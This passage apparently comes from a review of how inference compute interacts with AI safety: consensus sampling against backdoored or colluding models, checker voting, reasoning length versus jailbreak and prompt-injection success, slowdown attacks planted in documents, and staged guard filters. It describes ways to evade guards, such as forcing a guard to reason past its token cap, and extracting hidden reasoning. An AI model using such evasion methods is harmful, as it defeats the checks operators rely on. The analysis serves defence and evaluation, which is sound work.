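Let *Z* be the probability that a round accepts its answer. It equals the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models assign to that answer. Without a cap on rounds, the method takes 1/Z rounds on average. With a cap of *R* rounds, it abstains with probability (1−Z)^R and takes (1−(1−Z)^R)/Z rounds on average. Each round requires generating one answer and having the models score it.

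| Z | Mean rounds, no cap | Mean rounds, R = 10 | Abstentions, R = 10 | Cap needed for at most 1% abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.5 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.6 | 90% | 459 |

With the cap at 10, compute rises less than fivefold from the first row to the last, while the method goes from answering almost everything to answering almost nothing. If an operator instead holds abstentions at 1%, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/Z. This growth is slower than in majority voting, where halving a judge's margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

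The extra rounds also weaken the guarantee. Two lemmas by Kalai and colleagues imply that, in the worst case, the risk is exactly (1−(1−Z)^R)/Z times the safe models' average risk. This multiple equals the mean number of rounds, and both are about 99 when Z = 0.01 and the cap is R = 459. The extra compute therefore gives the operator more answers but raises the worst-case risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can have both fewer abstentions and a lower worst-case risk.

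### What makes the models disagree

In the simplest case, with two models and *s* = 1, *Z* is their overlap, the total probability they share. Small differences compound over a long answer. Suppose the two models agree exactly, except that at every token each has a 1% chance of choosing something the other never would. Their overlap is 37% for a 100-token answer and 0.7% for a 500-token answer. The 500-token answer would take about 150 rounds of sampling, and a 1,000-token answer would take about 23,000.

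Real models may do better than this, because a model continuing a text tends to follow the conventions already in it. Kalai and colleagues still call low overlap a crucial limitation, and they expect the method to work better for short, constrained outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas, than for long free text.

A hostile model can lower *Z* even if none of its own answers are returned. Kalai and colleagues tested this with three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. The two honest sources were the same image model, so they agreed perfectly. But the hostile source gave zero probability to everything except its own picture, which by the formula halves *Z* from 1 to 0.5. For caps of one to four rounds, the predicted abstention rates were 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the measured rates on 30 prompts were 37%, 23%, 10% and 0%. No doctored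 picture was returned. The test confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how much separately built models overlap.

*Z* has a lower limit that holds for any hostile minority of models. For example, if two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, *Z* is at least 0.1 whatever the third does.

Noisy or unfamiliar requests should also lower *Z*, since differently trained models can disagree more on them, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure this. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses a simpler rule, answering a question only when four models agree, and its results give some idea of the size of the effect in mathematics. The models agreed on 93.5% of school-level problems, 53% of olympiad problems and 33% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition. Their agreed answers were right 98.5%, 92.5% and 100% of the time, so accuracy on the answered problems alone would make the AIME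 set look the easiest of the three when it is the hardest.

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) ran consensus sampling on language models trained on data from different sources, assuming only one safe model. In one test, two models had each learned to begin nearly every answer with its own label. Almost no complete answer was probable under both, so the method abstained on all 64 requests. In another test, where some models had learned to give bad medical advice, the method returned almost no medical answers.

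Narang and colleagues' alternative checks agreement at every token, so one disputed token doesn't cause the whole answer to be rejected. They then train a new model on the agreed answers. In the test with the labels, this model ended 94% of its answers with a joke, the one habit both sources had taught, and never used either label. The operator runs one model instead of several, but the developer still has to train them all.

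### Answering every request

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that a service that often abstains is of little use. Their Reliable Consensus Sampling runs the same *R* rounds but never abstains. If every round fails, it compares the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the probabilities from the models that assign that answer the highest probabilities, then returns the answer with the largest total.

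They tested both methods in simulation. They took the safe models' probabilities from three Qwen models run on two collections of harmful requests, and distorted these to produce the misbehaving models' probabilities. The "safe rate" is the share of requests answered by a safe model, so abstentions lower it just as bad answers do. The last column below is the share of requests left after subtracting safe answers and abstentions.

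| Misbehaving models | Method | Answer from a safe model | Abstained | Answer from a misbehaving model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Fewer than half | Reliable | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half | Original | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Half | Reliable | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding | Reliable | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

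Cui and colleagues report a fivefold gain in safety, averaged over the three settings. The gain holds for the safe rate, and the reliable version's answers are also more likely to come from a safe model. But the reliable version also lets through more answers from misbehaving models, about twice as many in the first and last settings. The original version is therefore safer for an operator who can tolerate abstentions but not a planted vulnerability. Such an operator could also pass the unanswered requests to a person.

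The reliable version and the original had similar latency. The reliable version took 7% longer than the original when fewer than half the models misbehaved, 17% less time when half did, and 14% less when models colluded. The original's latency rose by 18% when the share of misbehaving models rose to half.

Always answering adds a term to the guarantee. The risk is now at most *R* times the safe models' average risk plus (1−Z)^R · ρ, where ρ is the chance that a fallback answer is unsafe. At R = 10 and Z = 0.5 the extra term is at most 0.1%, but at Z = 0.1 it can reach 35%. Cui and colleagues argue that this term becomes negligible as *R* grows. It can't have been negligible in their experiments, because the original method abstained on more than 70% of requests and the reliable version must have used its fallback about as often. From the table, roughly 13% of these fallbacks returned a misbehaving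 model's answer in the first setting and 20% under collusion. When agreement between models falls, the reliable version gives worse answers where the original would have abstained, and worse answers are harder to notice than abstentions.

### Checkers that vote on each answer

Both methods need each model's exact probability for an answer, which many commercial services don't provide. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) uses votes instead. One model generates an answer, and *n* checkers, each a separate run of a language model, approve or reject it. The generator writes new answers until at least *t* checkers approve one.

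Let *b* be the share of generated answers that are bad, and let P_bad and P_good be the chances that a bad and a good answer get at least *t* approvals. An answer passes with probability

A = b·P_bad + (1−b)·P_good.

The share of released answers that are bad is b·P_bad/A. The average cost per released answer is (1+nc)/A, where *c* is the cost of one check and generating one answer has a cost of 1. *A* plays the same role as *Z* above.

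For a version published in 2026, Watts and Sokol tried this on a single algebra problem. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved it, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong final answer 62% of the time. Checkers approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones, and a check cost 0.29 times as much as an answer. With six checkers, the formulas give this trade-off:

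| Approvals required | Released answers that are wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No checkers | 62% | 1 |
| 3 of 6 | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| 4 of 6 | 3.7% | 8.8 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.6% | 15 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.08% | 48 |

The last step takes a lot of compute because a right answer gets all six approvals only 15% of the time. Noisier checkers also increase the compute needed. If they approved 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, requiring four approvals out of six would leave 17% of released answers wrong. Requiring ten out of seventeen would reduce this to about 3%, but would take 24 units of compute instead of 8.8.

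In the actual test, 15.6% of 1,000 released answers were wrong, at an average cost of 6.6. Watts and Sokol describe the rule as requiring four approvals out of six, but their predictions fit a threshold of three. Their 2024 version also effectively required three approvals, since it rejected an answer at four disapprovals.

In their other test, which was closer to a safety task, a customer-service bot running on the older GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it. Six checkers cut the leak rate from 22% to 3.2%, at a cost of about 10.8 by the formula. Each test used one prompt, and Watts and Sokol present the tests only as a proof of concept.

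### Does failure really fall exponentially?

Watts and Sokol claim that the failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises. If all bad answers in the password task have the same approval rate, they estimate that reducing failures to one in a trillion costs 41 times as much as an unchecked answer. When they instead use the approval rate of each sampled answer, since some leaks look more innocent than others, the estimate rises to 160 times. Both estimates extrapolate from 50 sampled answers, which could easily miss a convincing bad answer that appears once in a hundred tries.

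Such an answer would invalidate the claim, because the proof requires the answer with the highest approval rate to be safe. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can fully guarantee this when there are so many possible answers. Checkers that share errors are likely to violate the condition, because they all tend to approve the same bad answer.

Suppose that in the algebra task one generated answer in a hundred is wrong but so persuasive that 95% of checkers approve it, while the other rates stay roughly as measured. With 50 checkers and a threshold of 25, about 2.6% of released answers are wrong, at a cost of 40. Without these persuasive answers, about six in a million released answers would be wrong. Using 500 checkers and a threshold of 250 raises the cost to almost 380 but still leaves 2.6% of released answers wrong. If 45 of 50 checkers must approve, right answers almost never pass, so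 about 90% of released answers are wrong and the cost exceeds 1,400.

Persuasive wrong answers are common in practice, at least outside safety. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses public records of eight language-model judges, in which a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems convinced at least six judges. Iyengar also derives that, when the generator can keep trying, extra votes backfire if and only if they raise the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Going from one vote to the majority of nine raised acceptance by 5.2% for wrong answers and 2.6% for right ones, but the measured share of problems solved changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points.

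On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. Using nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, when the generator had 64 tries, raised the share of questions solved by 4.8 percentage points. The gain forecast from the judges' average error rates was 10 points, which was too high because the forecast didn't account for how the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

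Regeneration has a similar problem on hard requests even with a single fixed checker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this in programming, where unit tests decide which code to accept. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and code that passed the tests on the remaining hard tasks was more likely to be wrong. When the analysis penalized faulty code that passed, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

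## Models that reason longer when their input is disturbed

Consensus sampling and checker votes use more compute by drawing more answers, but a reasoning model can use more within a single answer because it writes out intermediate steps before it replies. The operator pays for these steps, called reasoning tokens, like any other output.

The number of reasoning tokens varies widely from input to input. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of problem to three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and DeepSeek-R1). The average for each kind ranged from 1,464 to 21,080 reasoning tokens, and problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad did not take the most. An operator therefore can't estimate the cost of an answer from how hard the question looks to a person.

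Users rarely see this cost. OpenAI and Anthropic hide the reasoning, and many applications are free or charge a flat subscription, so the company running the application pays for the extra tokens. The user notices a delay at most, though long answers can also slow other people's requests.

Developers also use reasoning as a safety measure. The extra steps let a model compare a request with its rules, or work out that an instruction came from a web page rather than the user. An operator can ask for more reasoning on high-stakes requests without retraining the model.

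### Reasoning as a defence against attacks

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned and how much effort the attacker made, then measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models against these attacks.

In many of the tests, the model had to solve a math problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. These are not safety tasks, but they show clearly whether an attack worked. The attacks included long lists of misleading examples, a program that learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts, and direct manipulation of the model's internal representation of the text. When the attacker's effort was held fixed, the success rate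 usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened when a model answered questions from web pages containing planted instructions, which is closer to how people use AI agents.

The attacks' success rate didn't always fall steadily as the model reasoned more. Some attacks failed at very low levels of reasoning, apparently because the model reasoned too little to carry out the attacker's instructions. They succeeded more often with slightly more reasoning, then less often as reasoning increased further. An operator who compared only the lowest levels could conclude that reasoning makes a model less safe.

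Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They tried to get the model to produce erotic, extremist or self-harm content, or to help with illicit acts. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tested each level with the 80 prompts from the other four.

| Level of reasoning | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
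|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The number of attempts barely differs among the three middle levels. The share of prompts from other levels that worked barely differs among the top three, where two percentage points are about two prompts. The levels are settings, not token counts, so the table doesn't show how much compute the extra protection took.

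More reasoning did not help with ambiguous requests. When the attacking program could rephrase a harmful request, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the harmful intent and asking for information that also has legitimate uses. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to a mismatch between the automatic grader and the model's own policy, and don't count them as failures of robustness. Even if they are right, longer reasoning can't resolve requests for which the policy has no clear answer.

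Attackers can also get a model to reason only briefly. These "think less" attacks worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. Operators can look for unusually short reasoning as a sign of an attack.

Unusually long reasoning is also a warning sign. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often, on average, in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues describe models stuck in unproductive loops. The pattern is compatible with the main result, because raising the level gives the model more room to reason in every case, while a case that takes far more reasoning than others at the same level is probably one the model can't handle. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that stopping such cases early would make them safer.

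### When the reasoning is visible

Zaremba and colleagues assumed that attackers see only the final answer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, dropped this assumption. They tested 12 open models and set their reasoning length directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made a model answer at once if it reached the limit and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

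When only final answers were judged, the results resembled OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at keeping a secret key from an attacker rose from about 60% to 80%. These gains took up to 160 times as many tokens. Extra reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests, which Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the time at every token budget.

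The results reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself. R1-Qwen-14B kept the planted instruction out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. Its score on secret keys fell by roughly 60%, and the models' scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If each reasoning token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, then a chain of *L* tokens does so with probability at least

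1 − (1−p)^L.

If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a secret, the risk of a leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The real chance probably varies from token to token, since a model may mention a secret early or never, but extending a text can't reduce the number of leaks in it.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key is exposed once it appears in visible reasoning, even if the final answer omits it. A planted instruction that appears only in the reasoning does less harm, because an attacker usually wants the model to act on it. Wu and colleagues accept this distinction, which makes the steep fall for R1-Qwen-14B on planted instructions less alarming than it looks.

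Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the problem if the model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of such tools, Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 87% of the time with 8,000. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition with fewer than 8,000 attempts, they extracted it at least ten times each from o1-preview and o1-mini.

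### When the input is unlike the training data

The other 2025 reply, *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues), concerns images, where OpenAI's method had worked less well. In OpenAI's tests, attacked pictures fooled a version of o1 with vision 39% of the time even at the highest level of reasoning tested. The paper proposes that extra compute helps more when the parts of a disturbed input resemble the training data, because a model can't apply its instructions to a picture it can't make sense of, however long it reasons.

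They compared three related models with different amounts of training on attacked images. Each model classified 200 attacked photographs, first with an answer of at most five tokens and then with up to 500 tokens of reasoning. The task was ordinary object recognition, not a safety task.

| Training on attacked images | Accuracy, short answer | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
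| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.5 |
| Some | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 |

McDonald and colleagues use a strict 1% threshold for statistical significance, and only the last two gains meet it. This makes the contrast look sharper than it is. A gain of 6.5 points is 13 photographs and a gain of 9.5 points is 19, so the first two models differ by six photographs. Two much larger models without this training gained 0.5 and 5 points, which also fits the hypothesis.

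A second experiment gives stronger support. An attacker with full access to the model adjusted the pixels step by step, and McDonald and colleagues counted the steps needed to succeed. They added compute crudely, by repeating the instruction to trust the text over the picture. With large changes to the pixels, five repetitions raised the average from 6.2 to 7.4 steps for the untrained model and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most heavily trained one. With smaller changes, which keep the picture closer to ordinary images, the model with some training also gained more, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2.

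For an operator, the value of extra reasoning therefore depends on how much special training the developer has already given the model. That training also lowered accuracy on undisturbed pictures. With reasoning, the model without special training got 82% of them right, and the most heavily trained model got 72.5%.

### Answers that stay correct while reasoning multiplies

Longer reasoning may protect a model, but an attacker can also try to lengthen the reasoning just to use up the operator's tokens. Kumar and colleagues studied this "slowdown" attack, in which the attacker alters a web page, document or code file that the model reads while working for someone else. The attacker tries to leave the model's answer unchanged so that the user notices nothing.

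The researchers tested nine models on 100 questions from FreshQA, which covers facts about the world, 100 from SQuAD, which asks about passages from Wikipedia, and 150 from MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a story. None of these is a safety benchmark.

A language model measured accuracy by comparing the claims in each answer with the known facts. The second measure, "contextual correctness", was 1 if an answer contained only material relevant to the user's question, ½ if it also contained unrelated material from the disturbance, and 0 if it contained only that unrelated material. People checked these judgments and corrected mistakes.

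Contextual correctness stayed between 93% and 100% for every model and dataset, but reasoning token use rose sharply. The largest reported increases were 13-fold on FreshQA, 46-fold on SQuAD and 12-fold on MuSR.

| Model and dataset | Reasoning tokens, undisturbed | Reasoning tokens, disturbed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 91%, 95% |
| o1, SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 100%, 100% |
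| o4-mini, MuSR (placing objects) | 290 | 3,530 | 54%, 46% |
| GPT-5, FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 | 84%, 80% |
| Claude 3.7, MuSR (murder mysteries) | 670 | 1,810 | 80%, 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MuSR (forming teams) | 440 | 600 | 56%, 54% |

Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every dataset, whether it normally needed 160 or 1,300. The attack therefore added a roughly constant 6,400 to 7,300 tokens, and the 46-fold increase on SQuAD mainly reflects how little reasoning those questions normally take. The number of added tokens is more useful than the multiple for estimating an operator's bill.

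Kumar and colleagues give a price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-5. At that price, reasoning for a million FreshQA questions would cost about $5,600 with undisturbed input and $36,100 with disturbed input.

Contextual correctness is also a weaker standard than accuracy, because a wrong answer to the right question can still score 100%. On MuSR, accuracy fell in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task and rose in the other six, for an average drop of about three points across all 27. Many of these changes are small enough to be chance, but the drops are too frequent to dismiss. Grok's accuracy on SQuAD also fell from 100% to 90%. The attack almost always left answers on topic and mostly preserved accuracy on factual questions, but it probably made answers slightly worse on tasks that required reasoning.

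Coding agents show more clearly that compute can rise while quality stays the same. Kumar and colleagues disturbed files that Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode read. These three programs use language models to write software. All three passed every unit test in every condition, but their reasoning tokens rose by factors of up to 4.3, 2.8 and 12.7, respectively. Counting only reasoning tokens would miss part of the increase. When the disturbance was in a code file, Claude Code's reasoning grew by 12%, from 225 tokens to 253, but its other output more than doubled, from 2,495 tokens to 5,314.

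Newer models were not more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable.

### Defences that move the damage from cost to accuracy

Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, which are commercial or open filters for malicious input, flagged none of the disturbed texts. Such filters look for prohibited content or typical signs of manipulation, and these texts contained neither.

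Kumar and colleagues then had a language model edit the outside material before the reasoning model read it, either by removing whatever seemed irrelevant to the question or by paraphrasing the text. They tested both methods on MuSR, against a general disturbance that fits any document and one tailored to the specific document.

| Defence | Disturbance | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
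| None | none | 540 | 60% |
| None | general | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | general | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | tailored | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | general | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | tailored | 820 | 40% |

The second row is doubtful because an attack is unlikely to raise accuracy from 60% to 100%. Every accuracy is a multiple of ten, which suggests very few cases per row. (For filtering against the tailored disturbance, the paper's text gives 40% instead of 30%.) Wherever a defence brought token use back near normal, accuracy ended up below the undisturbed 60%. An operator who monitored only token use would conclude that filtering worked against the tailored disturbance, even though accuracy had fallen by up to half. Each defence also adds a model call for the outside material, even when nobody has tampered with it.

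Kumar and colleagues suggest two further defences but don't test them. A smaller model could monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, or the operator could set the amount of reasoning in advance based only on the user's question, which an attacker can't alter. The second defence limits how much extra reasoning an attack can cause per question, but it also limits reasoning when documents are difficult for reasons unrelated to an attack.

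### Noise that lowers accuracy

The slowdown attack kept answers mostly intact by design, but three studies from 2026 found that ordinary noise damages them.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, built from 11 existing datasets that test reasoning, alignment, tool use and answering questions from documents. The benchmark adds a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative", which is text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. Across seven models and the three kinds of noise, the relative drop in score ranged from about 8% to 81%.

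The largest drop, 81% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, depends heavily on the choice of average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down, and this model's fell so far largely because it scored 0.8% on one tool-use task. The ordinary mean of the same 11 scores fell by about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

Some of the damage is relevant to safety. On BBQ, a test of social bias, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 93% to 33.7%. Lee and colleagues cite these drops as evidence that even random text causes misalignment, but random documents lowered the scores only to 90% and 87%.

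NoisyBench does report token use. Lee and colleagues grouped the added texts by their similarity to the question and found that models used more reasoning tokens and answered less accurately when the similarity was greater. The length of the added text did not explain the increase in tokens. The operator therefore pays for more tokens and gets less accurate answers, apparently because the model uses the extra tokens to examine text that only looks relevant.

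Special training can recover part of the loss. Lee and colleagues rewarded models for picking out the useful information as well as for answering correctly. This raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score with hard negatives from 41.6 to 44.4, compared with 42.3 when they rewarded only the answer. The developer does this training only once, although the gain for this model is small.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use tools to handle tasks such as flight bookings and shop orders. It added noise to the user's messages, such as contradictions or changes of subject, and to tool results, such as errors or missing data, but required every task to remain solvable. Across 24 models, accuracy dropped by an average of 20.8%. Noisy tools generally did more damage than noisy users, since an agent can often guess what a confused customer means but not whether a flight has free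 seats.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models often treat noise as meaningful and build an argument on it. Not all of their results support this. On one benchmark, noisy tools lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate from 71% to 48% without reasoning, but only from 73% to 57% with it. It is unclear whether those nine extra points justified the compute used for reasoning, because the main results give only success rates, although they list average tokens and average steps among their measures.

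Reasoning can make a model more sensitive to typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter with one from a neighbouring key in 10% of the words in four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning switched off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. On clean text, reasoning used more compute without improving accuracy.

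A misspelled word breaks into unusual pieces, and the smaller models that Zhu and colleagues examined directed too much attention to those pieces. The damage comes from this rather than from longer input. In a test on school mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, filler words such as "um" lengthened the average question from 59 tokens to 63 and barely changed accuracy (69.4% against 68.6%). Mistyped letters lengthened it only to 62 tokens but lowered accuracy to 64.2%. Input length is therefore a poor measure of how much noise a question contains. The comparison of GPT-5.4's two settings reports accuracy but not reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show whether the model also reasoned longer on the mistyped questions.

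### Safety checks that reason

A guard model is a separate model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. If it reasons before each verdict, the compute it uses can vary in the same way. Written reasoning also adds delay, because the model produces its tokens one after another. The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning, takes 792 milliseconds. Guards of the same size that reason in their internal state take about 57 milliseconds, but they leave no written reasoning for a human reviewer to read when a verdict looks wrong.

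The average token use of such a check can hide most of the variation. If nine checks in ten use 200 tokens and the tenth uses 6,000, the mean is 780, which is far from what any single check uses. The 95th percentile, which at most one check in twenty exceeds, is 6,000. An operator needs the mean to estimate the bill and the 95th percentile to set a time limit or token cap.

Setting the token cap too low can disable the safety check. In one test, three reasoning models used as safety judges were capped at 16 tokens, and their scoring collapsed. That is enough for a judge that only answers "safe" or "unsafe", but a reasoning model can use all 16 before it reaches a verdict, and the operator then pays for an incomplete or empty reply. A low score under such a cap is weak evidence about the model's judgment.

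A higher cap can fail in the same way on a smaller share of cases, but those are likely to be the ones that matter most. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 1% are hostile. Its developer tests the guard on ordinary conversations and sets the cap at 500 tokens because 99% of them need fewer. If 60% of hostile conversations need more, the guard still finishes 98.4% of all its checks, but 6,000 of the 10,000 hostile conversations get no verdict.

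The effect of a missing verdict depends on how the software handles it. If the software lets the conversation through, an attacker can evade the guard by making it reason past the cap. If the software blocks the conversation, the service turns away 9,900 harmless conversations a day, more than the number of hostile ones it stops this way. Human reviewers spending two minutes on each of the 15,900 unfinished cases would need 530 hours a day. A staged system would send these cases to a larger model first.

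The operator can also force a verdict at the cap, as Wu and colleagues did in their experiments. This avoids empty replies, but the verdict is only as good as a short chain of reasoning allows. With 100 tokens, QwQ-32B always answered but resisted planted instructions less than half as often as with 16,000. To find out whether a cap is safe, a developer has to test it on hostile and noisy conversations and count the unfinished and forced verdicts separately.

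## Staged checks that pass uncertain cases to a larger model or a person

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless and easy to judge, so running a large guard model on every one wastes most of its compute. A staged check instead runs a small classifier on every request, accepts its high-confidence results, and passes the rest to a slower model or a human reviewer. The compute and reviewer time needed then depend on the share of requests passed on, which noise or distribution shift can change from one day to the next.

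### The escalation rate and the cost of a case

If the cheap check costs c₁ per case, the slower one costs c₂ and the escalation rate is *e*, the average cost per case is

c₁ + e·c₂.

Every case goes through the fast first check, and escalated cases also go through the slower second one. The average compute per case is therefore c₁ plus the escalation rate times c₂, the same formula as for proxy certificates with fallback. If c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 50, the average case uses 2 units of compute when the escalation rate is 2%, and 11 when it is 20%. The higher rate requires five and a half times the compute, although neither check has changed. Staging uses less compute than running the slower check on every case until the escalation rate reaches 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 98% here.

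When a person does the slow check, much smaller escalation rates matter. Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a day and each review takes five minutes. An escalation rate of 0.5% means 50 reviews, or about 4 hours of work. A rate of 5% means 500 reviews and about 42 hours, so the operator needs five full-time reviewers instead of half of one.

### Coverage and selective risk

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, so the escalation rate is one minus the coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it should lower selective risk only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

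Suppose a classifier errs on 100 of 1,000 cases and sends reviewers the 200 on which it is least confident. If those 200 include 80 of the errors, 20 errors remain in the other 800 answers, and the selective risk (the error rate among the cases it answers) is 2.5%. If confidence is unrelated to errors, about 80 errors remain and the selective risk is still about 10%, although reviewers handle just as many cases.

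Guaranteeing a limit on selective risk, the error rate among the cases a detector judges, can require it to abstain often, even without distribution shift. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. Such detectors matter for safety monitoring, but the test traces came from mathematics, common-sense and general reasoning problems. When the detector judged every trace, it was wrong 32% of the time. To certify an error rate of at most 25%, it had to abstain on about 51% of traces. Raising the limit to 30% reduced abstention to 39%. If people had to check the abstentions among 10,000 traces at five minutes each, the 25% limit would require about 425 hours of review.

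Mohammad and colleagues also compare how much of the instability in such detectors comes from random differences between training runs and how much comes from distribution shift. In five of the six detectors they tested, randomness accounts for 27% to 30% of the instability and shift for the rest. Their conclusion that randomness accounts for over 80% fits only the sixth. If that conclusion held generally, averaging several trained copies would be a better use of compute than training for robustness to shift.

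### Text filters on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, measured how shift affects a staged filter against jailbreaks. The filter first checks each prompt against a list of suspicious text patterns. Prompts that match none of them go to LightGBM, a set of decision trees that works mainly from word frequencies and runs on an ordinary processor. LightGBM scores each prompt from 0 to 1, and the filter passes those between 0.35 and 0.65 to Mamba-130M, a small neural language model that needs a graphics processor.

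The familiar test prompts came from the same nine public collections as the training data. The disguised prompts were the familiar ones with swapped letters and invisible characters, and the unfamiliar prompts came from five collections held out of training. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so a perfect filter scores 1.

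| Test prompts | Passed to Mamba | F1, staged filter | F1, LightGBM alone | F1, Mamba alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.9% | 0.911 | 0.968 | 0.960 |
| Disguised | 3.8% | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.927 |
| Unfamiliar | 20.3% | 0.573 | 0.412 | 0.981 |

LightGBM costs $2.77 per million prompts and Mamba $6.80. Ignoring the pattern list, which costs almost nothing, the formula gives about $2.90 per million familiar prompts and $4.15 per million unfamiliar ones. The escalation rate rises more than tenfold but the bill rises by only 43%, because the larger model costs just two and a half times as much as the smaller one. (The paper's own estimate for unfamiliar prompts is $3.58, which leaves out what LightGBM costs on the prompts it passes on.)

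The loss of quality was far more serious. Without Mamba, the filter missed 2,307 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks. Mamba caught 397 of these, so about 1,910 attacks, or 60% of the total, still got through. The 397 must have been escalated, although Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as confident mistakes that bypassed escalation. Their explanation fits the rest. LightGBM had learned the vocabulary of its training attacks and gave unfamiliar words almost no weight, so it rated many new attacks as clearly harmless.

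Narrowing the band of scores that trigger escalation to between 0.45 and 0.55 lowered F1 on unfamiliar prompts from 0.573 to 0.478, but changed it by only 0.001 on familiar prompts. A developer who tuned the band on familiar prompts would therefore see no reason to use the wider band, which escalates more prompts.

The test doesn't show whether the operator should send every prompt to Mamba, because 97% of the unfamiliar prompts were attacks. A filter that blocked everything would score 0.985, which is higher than Mamba's score. Mamba's reported precision and recall imply that it blocked about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts in the set. A larger model isn't always a better second stage. Gemma-2B has about 15 times as many parameters as Mamba but scored only 0.687 on the disguised prompts.

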